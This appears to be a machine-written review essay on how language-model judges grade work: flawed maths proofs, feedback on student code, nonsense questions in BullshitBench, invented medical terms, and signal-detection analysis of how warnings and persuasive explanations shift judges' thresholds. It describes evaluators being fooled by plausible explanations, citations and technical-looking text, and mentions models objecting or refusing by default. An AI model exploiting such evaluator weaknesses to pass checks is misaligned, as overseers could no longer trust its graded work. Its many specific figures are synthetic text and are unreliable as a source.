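A marking scheme can also make judges stricter. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had experts and model judges grade ProofBench, a set of 435 proofs of 145 competition problems, again from 0 to 7. The table shows each judge's average grade minus the experts' average, in points, so a positive figure means the judge graded too generously.

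| Judge | Released | Trojan-Bench, with scheme and solution | Trojan-Bench, with neither | ProofBench, with scheme and solution | ProofBench, with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | +3.1 | +0.8 | +1.8 | +2.6 |
| o3 | 2025 | – | – | 0.0 | +0.9 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | +1.0 | −0.6 | +0.3 | +1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | +1.4 | +1.6 | – | – |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | +1.9 | −1.0 | – | – |

With the scheme, GPT-4o and GPT-5 graded more leniently on Trojan-Bench and less leniently on ProofBench. Ospanov and colleagues found the same reversal in two Qwen3.5 models.

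The most likely reason is that the flawed proofs have different origins. Those in Trojan-Bench are altered copies of the correct solution, so they still follow the outline in the marking scheme, and a judge that looks for the outline will find it. Those in ProofBench are models' own failed attempts, which are less likely to follow the official outline, so the scheme helps the judge notice what is missing. If this explanation is right, a proof misleads the judge by resembling the expected answer, not only in the theorems it names but also in its definitions and the order of its steps.

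### Errors in both directions

Ma and colleagues built their best judge, ProofGrader, from o3. It has the correct solution and the marking scheme, and combines five separate gradings. Its grades differ from the experts' by an average of 0.93 points.

Ma and colleagues report that ProofGrader gave too much credit 10.8% of the time and too little 12.2% of the time. If technical appearance pushed grades up and nothing pushed them down, too much credit should have been the more common error. The percentages match 47 and 53 of the 435 proofs, so they probably refer to the whole set, although the researchers examined only 50 of the worst disagreements by hand.

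ProofGrader gave some proofs too much credit because they followed the structure of the marking scheme or used a sophisticated framework, such as a specially invented transformation, even though their central claims were false. It also treated fatal errors as small gaps in justification. It gave other proofs too little credit because it penalised an early slip in an otherwise correct argument, deducted marks twice for one flaw, or required justification for very small steps.

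The appearance of rigour can raise some grades while fussiness lowers others, leaving the average near zero. But the evidence for this comes from the researchers' reading of individual cases. They didn't test it by simplifying the framework in a flawed proof and having ProofGrader mark it again.

A judge can also seem lenient because it is uncertain. Without the scheme and correct solution, o3 gave weak proofs, those the experts graded 0 to 2, an average of 1.7 points too many. Its grades for strong proofs, those the experts graded 5 to 7, were 0.8 points lower than when it had the scheme. A judge that couldn't tell good proofs from bad ones and gave everything a 3 would show the same pattern. It would be lenient towards weak proofs because it lacked information, not because their wording impressed it.

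### University-level proofs

QEDBench covers harder mathematics, with 272 problems at the upper-undergraduate and early graduate level. Five models from 2025 wrote the proofs: o3-deep-research, GPT-5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Forty-eight experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading them on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.9 or more is a pass. Seven model judges then graded the same proofs.

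The experts' average score was 0.795. The average was higher for Llama 4 Maverick (by 0.106), Qwen 2.5 Max (by 0.083), Gemini 3 Pro (by 0.060) and GPT-5.2 Pro (by 0.035). Gonzalez and colleagues also highlight larger differences, including +0.18 for Claude Opus 4.5, +0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, +0.30 for Qwen and +0.36 for Llama, but each of these is the model's highest value for any single subject.

Averages are of little use for telling whether a judge catches errors. For each judge, the next table gives the share of proofs it passed among those the experts failed, and the share it failed among those the experts passed.

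| Judge | Released | Flawed proofs passed | Sound proofs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 34% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 35% | 16% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 39% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 41% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 42% | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | January 2025 | 60% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 72% | 3% |

In these runs, the judges' rubric also penalised advanced theorems used without a derivation, so the judges should have been a little stricter than the experts. With the experts' rubric, Llama passed 75% of the flawed proofs, DeepSeek-V3 40% and GPT-5.2 Pro 38%.

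Some of these mistakes are minor. An expert score of 0.75 counts as a fail, but it can describe a nearly correct proof with one small, isolated error. A judge that gave such a proof 0.9 would be counted as passing a flawed proof, although its score was only one step higher on the scale than the expert's.

A judge can also match the experts' pass rate by making mistakes in both directions. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. With their rubric, DeepSeek-V3 failed 12.3% of the sound proofs and passed 39.6% of the flawed ones, so it passed

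0.677 × 87.7% + 0.323 × 39.6% ≈ 72% of all proofs.

Of the seven judges, this one came closest to the experts' rate, but only because the sound proofs it rejected partly offset the flawed ones it accepted.

Leniency also varied by subject. The judges were most lenient in combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct an object that meets exact conditions. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 lower than the experts did. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts in this field accept proofs that omit standard steps, while the judges mark such proofs down.

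### False statements and impossible shapes

Some QEDBench problems asked for a proof of something false. In one, a solver model "proved" the statement by claiming that K[x, y], the polynomials in two variables x and y with coefficients in a field K, is a principal ideal domain. This claim is false. In a principal ideal domain, any two elements with no common factor have multiples that add up to 1. The polynomials x and y have no common factor, but x·f + y·g has a constant term of zero for all polynomials f and g, so it can never equal 1.

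An expert scored this proof 0. Gonzalez and colleagues report that nearly every model judge gave 0.9 to proofs of the false statement. Missing knowledge probably doesn't explain the high scores, because the fact about K[x, y] is in standard algebra textbooks. The judges may have recognised a named property without checking it, or they may have treated the question as sound. Nonsense questions are a more direct test of the second habit.

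Another problem asked solvers to prove that a network has a unique minimum spanning tree (the cheapest set of links that connects every point) exactly when two properties hold. The statement is also false, and one solver gave a counterexample. DeepSeek-V3 scored that answer 0.75, deducting marks because the solver hadn't proved what the question asked. Gemini 3 Pro deducted marks for a similar reason when it gave 0.9 to an answer that rejected the statement. Gonzalez and colleagues say the judges penalised solvers for being right.

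DeepSeek-V3 deducted marks for a bad reason, but its score of 0.75 may still have been too generous. It accepted the solver's further claim that the second property alone is equivalent to having a unique tree. An expert who graded GPT-5 Pro's answer to the same problem called that claim wrong and scored the answer 0.25.

In a third problem, solvers had to build a symmetric Venn diagram from identical convex polygons, which is impossible for six or more sets. Llama 4 Maverick scored one attempt 0.9 and praised its rigour and its use of a named result, the Edelman–Jamison bound. Gemini 3 Pro recognised that no such diagram exists but still gave an attempt 0.5. The experts' grades weren't consistent either. One expert gave Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempt 0.75 while calling it wrong and citing evidence that the construction is impossible.

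Gonzalez and colleagues had each judge give a score before justifying it. Llama's praise for the named bound may therefore be a justification for a score that had other causes, so it is not direct evidence that technical names raise scores.

### Feedback on buggy programs

Model judges can also be lenient on text with little technical language. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) collected 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. They had 14 models, dating from 2023 (GPT-4) to 2025, write feedback on the mistakes and then judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts also marked all the feedback from six of the models.

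Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Overall accuracy hides this failure, because only about 7.5% of the items were invalid. A judge that accepted 96% of valid items and rejected 25% of invalid ones would be right

0.925 × 96% + 0.075 × 25% ≈ 91% of the time.

A judge that accepted everything without reading it would be right 92.5% of the time.

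Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. It rejected 53.5% of the invalid items, the most of any judge, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones. By the same calculation, it was right about 82% of the time, so a developer choosing a judge by overall accuracy would rank it below one that never objects. But it was better at distinguishing valid feedback from invalid. Its acceptance rate was 37 points higher for valid feedback, compared with 21 points for the judge in the example above.

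When so few items are invalid, accepting by default is reasonable for a judge that can't check them, but less so when checking is easy. About a fifth of the invalid items referred to code that wasn't in the student's program, which a judge could discover by reading it. Jain and colleagues' main figures combine these items with other wrong advice, so they don't show whether the judges caught them more often than the rest.

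Combining the 14 judges helped little because they tended to miss the same errors. A majority vote caught 19% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting an item when any four judges objected raised this to 31%.

Judging a program directly may be easier than judging advice about it. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested a judge on patches (proposed code changes), giving it a rubric for each one. The judge was lenient, wrongly accepting 22 of the 25 patches on which it disagreed with the human consensus. But the human raters had also disagreed at first about 14 of those 22. When the judge rejected a patch, it was right about 94% of the time.

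The most recent judges in these studies of code are Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) compared them with existing judges on software-engineering tasks in November 2026 and found no consistent gain. It measured agreement with human ratings, so the result doesn't show whether newer models catch more errors. The proof judges above date from 2024 to early 2026, and their error rates may overstate those of current models, which are much better at mathematics.

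### Technical language or general leniency

The strongest evidence that model judges are lenient in general comes from answers with no mathematical argument. In QEDBench, some answers contained only a restatement of the problem and an error message because the solver had failed to respond. The experts gave these 0. GPT-5.2 Pro, the judge whose average score was closest to theirs, repeatedly gave them 0.25 or 0.5, and its explanation in one case was that the credit was for context and formatting. It also gave 0.25 to coherent proofs of unrelated theorems. These scores are below a pass, but they suggest that the judge tended to avoid giving 0.

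GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 marked the Trojan-Bench solutions too high when they had a marking scheme and too low when they didn't. Their leniency depended on what they had to compare the proof with, so a fixed tendency to avoid low marks can't explain all the results.

Researchers have also found that model reviewers sometimes accept fabricated research papers, which could result from leniency, the appearance of rigour, or both.

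None of the studies above compared the same flawed step with and without a theorem's name, which could test whether the name leads judges to give more credit. Trojan-Bench comes closest, since 18 of its 71 inserted errors are misapplied theorems and 27 are logical gaps. If names mislead judges, judges should miss misapplied theorems more often than equally serious gaps. But the main results combine all types of error, and many of the solutions contain more than one.

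Gonzalez and colleagues tested technical notation more directly by comparing how densely each proof used LaTeX, the typesetting code for mathematical symbols, with the judges' scores. The correlation was 0.17 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.16 for Llama 4 Maverick, the two judges that passed flawed proofs most often. For GPT-5.2 Pro it was −0.04, which could be due to chance.

These are simple correlations, so Qwen and Llama might have been rewarding better proofs that happened to contain more notation. But GPT-5.2 Pro graded the same proofs and agreed with the experts more closely than either of them did. If denser proofs had been better, its scores should have risen with density too, but they didn't. Qwen and Llama therefore probably gave some credit for notation itself, though not much, since a correlation of 0.17 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in scores.

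## Whether models notice invented terms and false premises

A false premise is easy to miss when the question is about something else. For example, someone answering "By how much do GPS clocks run slow?" may focus on the amount and not notice that the clocks actually run fast. The judges that gave high marks to proofs of false statements may have made a similar mistake.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) measures how the wording of a falsehood affects whether one small model, Minerva-7B, repeats it. It presents a falsehood about each of 25 facts in five ways, with the same question and the same invitation to correct it each time. The model answered wrongly for 3 of the 25 facts when the prompt stated the falsehood as a premise, and for 18 when the prompt presupposed it. Ignorance can't explain the difference, because the facts were the same. Across all five wordings the model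 made 29 errors, and in 25 of them the researchers could read the correct answer in its internal layers while its output repeated the falsehood. Larger models may be harder to mislead in this way, but the result is a reason to test claims inside questions separately from claims that a judge has to mark.

### Real words that don't fit together

BullshitBench, by Peter Gostev, is a set of questions that sound technical but have no sensible answer. One is about the "per-paragraph fiduciary intensity" of a board resolution.

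The intensity of fiduciary duty per paragraph of a board resolution is a meaningless measurement, although each term in it is real. A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act loyally and carefully on someone else's behalf, and company directors owe one to their company. A board resolution is the formal record of a decision, and it has paragraphs. Intensity per unit is an ordinary kind of measurement, as in rainfall per hour. But the duty belongs to the directors and isn't a quantity that varies from one paragraph to the next, so there is nothing to measure. Someone might reasonably want to know which paragraphs expose the directors to legal risk, but a good answer would point out that this is a different question.

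Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash replied that fiduciary intensity "is not a standard legal term, but we can define it", and then built a scoring system based on its definition. All three of the benchmark's judges gave the response the lowest mark.

The phrase is hard to dismiss at a glance because nearly all of it comes from company law. "Pyloric resonance frequency calibration" in databases, an example from the blogger Ashita Orbis's *Benchmarking "Bullshit Detection"*, is easier to spot for anyone who knows that the pylorus is the outlet of the stomach.

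Both phrases sound very technical but are low in specificity, since no observation could count against a figure for fiduciary intensity. BullshitBench therefore mainly tests whether models give credit to expert vocabulary.

### Scores from 2% to 91%

The second version of the benchmark has 100 questions, 40 on software and 15 each on finance, law, medicine and physics. The project's repository, petergpt's *BullshitBench v2*, lists 13 techniques for writing the questions, including inventing a plausible framework, applying a real mechanism to the wrong thing, and setting a "specificity trap".

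Three model judges (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) mark every answer. An answer gets 2 for clearly rejecting the premise, 1 for raising a problem but working with the premise anyway, and 0 for accepting the nonsense. The final score is the average of the three marks.

In an article for Arena, a platform for comparing AI models, Gostev reports results for 88 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. The rate of clear pushback ranged from 2% for models such as GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Large to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows how three developers' models changed over time.

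| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Latest in the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1: 43% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 79% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 91% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 15% | Gemini 3 Pro: 48% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 37% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 12% | – | GPT-5.4: 48% |

Gostev understates OpenAI's progress in concluding that its models and Google's have not improved much. OpenAI's models gained 36 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, as many as Anthropic's gained between Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's models started higher and made their gain much faster. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* dates the change to late 2025, before which every developer's models accepted nonsense at least half the time.

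Larger models tended to do better, but size explains only part of the difference in scores. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 scored 78% with 397 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), while DeepSeek V3.2 scored 13% with 685 billion.

In May 2026 Gostev added GPT-5.5 chat, which clearly pushed back on 34 questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27. Its rate of clear pushback was lower than GPT-5.4's best. Developers have since released stronger models, so none of these figures show how the best current models perform.

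### Noticing nonsense and declining to answer

The main objection to these scores is that they combine whether a model notices the nonsense with whether it then refuses to go along with it. In *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique*, Ashita Orbis examined 8,000 published answers and the instructions given to the judges. Under those instructions, an answer that treats the invented term as a metaphor and then answers the question gets 0, the same as one that shows no suspicion. Gemini's reply about fiduciary intensity shows the problem, because Gemini told the user that the term wasn't standard.

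To see how common this was, Orbis searched the failed answers for phrases such as "not a real concept" and found them in 194 of 3,242, or about 6%. Orbis calculated that giving those answers 1 instead of 0, on the scale from 0 to 2, would raise Anthropic's average from 1.35 to 1.36, OpenAI's from 0.77 to 0.78, and Google's from 0.63 to 0.68.

The 6% is probably too low. The same phrases turned up in only 33% of the answers that got full marks for clear pushback, although such answers must have objected in some form of words. If the search missed objections in the failed answers at the same rate, the real share would be about

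6% ÷ 0.33 ≈ 18%.

That figure is rough, because a model that objects and carries on may word its objection differently. But a much looser search barely changes the ranking. When Orbis also counted words such as "metaphor" and "analogy", which appear more often in failed answers than in successful ones, about a quarter of the failures matched. Giving all of those a mark of 1 would still leave OpenAI and Google more than half a point behind Anthropic.

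The objection is stronger against the headline percentage, which gives no credit for a partial challenge. GPT-5.5 chat is 57 points behind Sonnet 4.6 when only clear pushback counts. When any objection counts, GPT-5.5 chat scores 73% and Sonnet 4.6 scores between 91% and 100%, depending on how many of the nine answers in which it did not clearly push back were partial challenges. The gap is then between 18 and 27 points, so more than half of the 57-point gap comes from what the models did after objecting.

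A score of 1, for a partial challenge, doesn't reliably show that a model noticed the main problem, because an answer can earn it by raising a side issue instead. The judges also disagree about when to give a 1. Claude gave it to 22% of answers, GPT-5.2 to 19% and Gemini to 5%. For answers whose average score fell between 0 and 1, GPT-5.2 gave a 1 about 90% of the time and Gemini less than 1% of the time. All three judges gave a 1 to the same answer in only 3.8% of cases.

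Favouritism among the judges is a smaller problem. GPT-5.2 scored OpenAI's models 0.26 higher than the other two judges did, but its score for them, calculated from the averages, was about 0.94, still far below the roughly 1.40 it gave Anthropic's models. The Claude judge scored Claude models slightly lower than the other judges did. Orbis disclosed that it did the analysis with Claude Code, an Anthropic product, and published the scripts for others to check.

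Whether a model should get credit for noticing depends on what the score is meant to measure. The judges have to decide whether the user would still believe the nonsense after reading the answer, and Orbis accepts that this is a sound test for safety. Remarking that the name of an invented disease is unusual does little to protect a patient who also receives a detailed treatment plan for it. But if the score is meant to measure whether expert vocabulary fools models, an answer that calls a term non-standard and openly makes up a meaning for it is a much milder failure than one that explains the term as if it were established.

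### Longer reasoning often didn't help

Letting a model reason longer before it answered was as likely to lower its BullshitBench score as to raise it. Orbis compared 25 pairs of results in which the same model ran at different reasoning settings. More reasoning raised the score in 8 pairs, lowered it in 11 and made no real difference in 6. On the scale from 0 to 2, Anthropic's models gained 0.04 on average, while OpenAI's lost 0.09, Google's lost 0.10 and Moonshot's Kimi models lost 0.27.

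Gostev suggests that reasoning training teaches models to solve whatever problem they are given, so they put more effort into constructing an answer and none into checking whether the question makes sense. Pradhan and Goley gave a similar explanation for why models accept impossible statistics, and reasoning made no difference in their experiment either.

Orbis blames the scoring instead. The judges are instructed to consider whether the answer outweighs the pushback, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. Reasoning lengthened non-Claude models' answers by an average of 155 characters and shortened Claude's by 47, and scores tended to fall where answers grew.

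This explanation is weaker than Orbis suggests. The other models' answers averaged about 4,000 characters, so 155 more is a small change. The correlation between the change in length and the change in score was −0.38, which accounts for about 14% of the variation. Causation may also run the other way, because a model that accepts a nonsense question has more to write than one that rejects it.

Orbis's best example can also support either side. Without extra reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro answered a legal question by saying "There is zero attributable elasticity", and got full marks. With reasoning, it called the same question "a magnificent question", drew on theories from psychology, and got 0 from every judge. Orbis interprets the second answer as showing deeper understanding, which the instructions penalized. But a model fooled by the question would also praise it and answer it. The second answer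 was only 29% longer, so length alone is unlikely to explain the drop in score.

Both explanations could be partly right. The average loss across all 18 non-Claude pairs was 0.04, so there is no large effect to explain outside a few model families.

### What sound and plain questions would add

All 100 questions are nonsense, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. Some of Claude's lead could come from a general readiness to object. Orbis cites research by Anthropic in which Claude refused potentially problematic requests up to seven times as often as other models, though those requests involved conflicts between values, not invented terms.

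A model that refused every question would come first on BullshitBench, so a test of whether models notice false premises should also include answerable questions. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) does this for a language model that runs on people's own devices. On 110 questions with a false premise, such as one about a property of something that doesn't exist, the model made up an answer 69.1% of the time and otherwise declined or corrected the premise. It wrongly declined only one of 150 answerable questions (0.7%). It was therefore about 30 percentage points more likely to decline when it should than when it shouldn't, while a model that refused everything would have a gap of zero.

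A Gemma model made up answers to about 26% of a set of false-premise questions, and a Llama model of similar size did so for about 13% of the same questions, so this failure isn't inevitable even in small models.

Some questions are hard to classify as sound or unsound. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) uses a version of FalseQA, a public set of questions with false premises, that has 687 answerable and 687 unanswerable questions. While cleaning the data, the researchers found one question under both labels: "How to light and put out the fire at the same time?" This is impossible with one fire but easy with two. Some of BullshitBench's questions also make sense if read generously, for example by taking "fiduciary intensity" as a loose term for legal risk.

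BullshitBench also has no plain-language versions of its questions. The question about fiduciary intensity could be reworded as "How dutiful is each paragraph of this decision?", which keeps the mistake but removes the legal vocabulary. If models rejected the plain version and accepted the technical one, the vocabulary would be misleading them. If they accepted both equally often, they would simply tend to answer whatever people ask. Without such pairs, a low score could have either explanation.

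Nor does the "specificity trap" isolate specificity, despite its name, because the benchmark has no vaguer version of the same false premise for comparison.

### Invented tests and signs in a patient's case

Omar, Klang and colleagues (2025) planted false terms in a more realistic setting. For *Multi-model assurance analysis*, they wrote 300 simulated patient cases, which doctors checked. Each case contained one fabricated laboratory test, physical sign or disease. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* gives two examples, a test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign".

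The invented names are convincing because their parts are real. Serum is the liquid left when blood clots, laboratories measure hundreds of substances in it, and somatostatin is a real hormone. Everything except one detail makes sense in these cases, so a model can produce plenty of useful information without taking that detail into account. This differs from a nonsense question about databases, where the whole request stops making sense once the reader notices the trick.

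Six models treated the invented detail as real in 50% to 82% of cases. Respan's *Clinical AI hallucination*, a software vendor's summary, gives the average as 65.9%. A one-line warning in the prompt cut the average to 44.2%. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, didn't help.

These rates may overstate how often the models accepted the invented terms as real. According to Respan, the researchers counted answers that repeated the planted detail as well as those that elaborated on it. A model that writes "the patient's serum neurostatin was raised" may only be copying the notes. Explaining what a raised level means is much stronger evidence that the model accepted the term, because it has to make up the explanation.

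Trusting the notes is also more reasonable here than in BullshitBench, because medicine has many rare tests and a reader who doesn't recognise one is usually right to assume that the hospital ran it. The sensible response is to say that the test is unfamiliar and interpret the rest of the case.

*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), by much the same group, tested a newer model, GPT-5. According to Respan, GPT-5 took up the invented detail in 65% of cases, compared with 53% for its predecessor, GPT-4o. With a warning, GPT-5's rate fell to 7.67%, according to another vendor's summary, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*. The warning therefore removed nearly nine tenths of GPT-5's errors, compared with about a third in the six earlier models.

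The most likely explanation is that GPT-5 could recognise most of the invented terms but didn't question them unless prompted. That would match the models that spotted an impossible interval as reviewers but passed over it in a busy chat. The other possibility is that the warning made GPT-5 suspicious of anything unfamiliar. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by including cases with rare but genuine tests. This would also show whether the warning leads GPT-5 to dismiss real test results as fictional, which could do as much harm as accepting fake ones.

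A later and much larger study from the same hospital system tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts. According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation*, the false claims came from discussions on social media and public forums, real discharge notes into which the researchers had inserted one false recommendation, and the 300 simulated cases. Eyal Klang, a co-author of the study, concludes that for these models "what matters is less whether a claim is correct than how it is written".

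The study could test the second half of that sentence because it compared different ways of writing. The first half goes further than the design allows, because every prompt contained misinformation and there were no correct claims to compare with the incorrect ones. If the models had accepted false recommendations in discharge notes 40% of the time and true ones 95% of the time, correctness would matter a great deal, but a study of false claims alone would not show it.

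### Has training removed the habit?

Gostev thinks developers can train models to detect nonsense, since neither size nor reasoning accounts for Claude's lead. The speed of the rise supports this. Memorised questions are unlikely to explain the rise, because Sonnet 4.6 is a judge for version 2, so it was already finished when Gostev scored that version. The improvement was also broad, with Claude models and models trained on Claude's output together averaging higher than unrelated models on all 100 questions.

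More direct evidence comes from medicine. Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* reports that models such as GPT-4 consistently complied with illogical requests that would produce false medical information, even though they had the knowledge to see what was wrong. Further training on how to handle such requests improved their answers.

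Training a model on the output of another model that pushes back on nonsense questions doesn't seem to be enough to teach it to do the same. Anthropic says that Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek trained models on Claude's output, with MiniMax using more than 13 million exchanges. Orbis found that these models averaged 0.65 on BullshitBench, against 0.66 for models with no known connection to Claude. This may be because few of the exchanges involved a nonsense question.

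Progress on one set of questions may not carry over to another either. GPT-5.5 chat accepted the nonsense in 27% of version 2's questions but in 49% of version 1's (27 of 55). Version 1 is older and covers general subjects instead of technical fields. If the model had only learned published questions, it should have done at least as well on the older set. The result is also evidence against the idea that technical vocabulary causes models to accept nonsense, though the two sets may differ in difficulty for other reasons.

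Models still miss other kinds of technical error, which is the clearest sign that they have learned something narrow. Claude Sonnet 4.5 pushed back clearly on 79% of BullshitBench's questions, but it seldom questioned the impossible interval in Pradhan and Goley's chats. Claude Opus 4.5, from the same generation, gave passing grades to many of the university-level proofs that experts had failed.

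These tasks require different skills. A model can reject "fiduciary intensity" because nothing it has learned connects those words in that way. The impossible interval and the flawed proofs combine familiar ideas in familiar ways, so a model has to do the arithmetic or follow the argument to find the fault. Training a model to distrust strange phrases could raise its BullshitBench score a lot without making it any more likely to check arithmetic or arguments.

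## Whether instructions, evidence and tools make a model check

A judge that rejects more false claims after a warning may have started checking them, or it may be rejecting more claims whether they are true or false. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates these two changes.

### Sensitivity and criterion

In this theory, each claim gives the judge some amount of evidence that it is valid, and the judge accepts the claim if the amount passes a threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the average evidence for valid claims and the average for invalid ones. The criterion is the position of the threshold, so it describes how ready the judge is to accept claims in general. Both can be calculated from two percentages:

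sensitivity = z(valid claims accepted) − z(invalid claims accepted)

criterion = −½ × [z(valid claims accepted) + z(invalid claims accepted)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A judge with a sensitivity of 0 can't tell valid claims from invalid ones, and lowering a judge's criterion makes it accept more of both.

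Suppose a judge accepts 90% of valid claims and 60% of invalid ones. Someone then warns it that some claims are false, and the rates fall to 70% and 31%.

| | Valid accepted | Invalid accepted | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the warning** | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| **After the warning** | 70% | 31% | 1.02 | −0.01 |

The warning made the judge more cautious, which nearly halved the number of invalid claims it accepted, but the judge got no better at telling valid claims from invalid ones. The effect on accuracy depends on how many of the claims are valid. If half are valid, the judge's accuracy rises from 65% to 69.5%, but if nine in ten are valid, it falls from 85% to 70%.

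The gap between the two acceptance rates also grew, from 30 to 39 points, so a wider gap doesn't prove better discernment. Among the judges of feedback on students' programs, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a gap of 37 points, compared with 21 for a hypothetical, more lenient judge. Both had a sensitivity of about 1.07, so by this measure Gemini was stricter but no more discerning.

These formulas assume that the evidence varies equally for valid and invalid claims. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version without this assumption. It also points out that two models can separate right answers from wrong ones equally well but use very different thresholds, and so need different remedies.

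Sensitivity also helps distinguish a judge that can't check from one that can but doesn't. If an instruction raises sensitivity without helping the judge find the answer, the judge already had an ability it wasn't using. If only the criterion moves, the judge may lack the ability, or the instruction may have failed to make the judge use it.

### Explanations that lower the threshold

A plausible explanation can shift a judge's criterion even when the judge can see the evidence. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 judges an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. The images included medical scans and charts. Of the 180 answers in the main set, 96 were wrong. The researchers then added an 80-to-100-word explanation supporting the answer and changed nothing else.

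On average, the judges rejected fewer wrong answers with an explanation than without one (29.7% vs. 42.4%), but also fewer correct answers (12.6% vs. 23.3%). The criterion fell by 0.39, while the average change in sensitivity, 0.04, could easily be due to chance. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so the change would be hard to notice from accuracy alone.

The text made judges less likely to reject an answer only if it supported that answer. Vague filler about "key visual elements" made them slightly more likely to reject answers, and an explanation borrowed from another question made them much more likely to. Cai and colleagues also rewrote the explanations using 41 persuasion techniques, which on average worked no better than the plain explanation. The technique closest to adding specificity, packing the explanation with information, reduced the rejection of wrong answers by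 14.4 points, compared with an average of 12.7 across techniques when the writer could see the image.

These judges weren't very discerning. Their average rejection rates without explanations correspond to a sensitivity of about 0.5, and they answered only 52% of the questions correctly themselves. A judge that can't read a scan can reasonably give some weight to a description of what it shows.

That excuse doesn't apply to a second set of 70 easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time. Persuasive explanations still lowered the share of wrong answers the judges rejected from 84% to 77%. But this set included no correct answers to judge, so it can't show whether the judges became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones or just more likely to accept any answer.

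Explanations swayed stronger judges less. The eight open-weight models rejected wrong answers about 20 points less often when they had an explanation, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected them more often. Longer supporting text may also count against correct work in some settings. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) predicts that detailed records of procedure will make some model overseers reject more sound recommendations, because each added step gives them more to verify.

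Cai and colleagues also tried adding one-sentence instructions for ten of the judges. The sensitivities below are calculated from the average rejection rates.

| Condition | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40.2% | 22.5% | 0.51 |
| Persuasive explanation | 24.4% | 11.3% | 0.52 |
| Same, told to be conservative | 30.4% | 14.3% | 0.55 |
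| Same, told to find its own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% | 0.51 |

Sensitivity also stayed near 0.5 when models were told to summarise the explanation or warned that it might be biasing or persuasive. Google's Gemma 3 12B behaved like the model in the invented example. Telling it to be conservative raised its rejection rate from 25.8% to 48.5% for wrong answers and from 9.8% to 24.8% for correct ones, but its sensitivity stayed at 0.64. The retrained reward models may have changed in the same way, since they began to penalise jargon but showed no sign of having learned which jargon people dislike.

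Telling a judge to find its own answer might make it check, but these judges had little or no room to reason before giving their verdicts, so they may not have followed the instruction. The remedies below change what the judge is given or what it has to do.

### Removing citations from view

One option is to remove the cue before the judge compares the answers. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) built 200 pairs of answers to questions from HotpotQA, a public question set. Both answers in a pair have the same content, but one displays source titles, citation markers or similar features, so the right verdict is always a tie. GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 86% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash each chose it about half the time. Extra length alone didn't account for this.

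Telling the judges to ignore citations removed the preference, but the judges then often failed to choose the better-supported answer. In a further 100 pairs, both answers reached the correct conclusion, but the one with citations left out or weakened a supporting step. Two people independently preferred the answer without citations in 91 of these pairs. When the instructions put correctness first, Claude chose the better-supported answer 71.5% of the time and DeepSeek 79%, and they called the other pairs ties. Under the strictest instructions, GPT-5.5 chose it 2% of the time. Some of these ties are defensible because both conclusions were correct.

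Zhao and colleagues propose a protocol that calls the model twice. The first call reduces each answer to a record of its conclusion, supporting steps, and any unsupported claims or omissions, without citations. The second call compares the two records. Five judges using this protocol picked the better-supported answer in 96.5–100% of comparisons.

Neither conclusion was false, so that figure doesn't measure how often the judges found the truth. In the first call, the model also notes what each answer leaves out, so much of the judging may happen before the comparison starts. In another headline result, the instructions to ignore citations cut wins for the worse answer with citations from 50.5% to 0%. People mostly considered those pairs ties, so the 50.5% doesn't mean that the judges had been wrong half the time. When one answer was clearly incorrect, the judges chose the correct one at least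 93% of the time.

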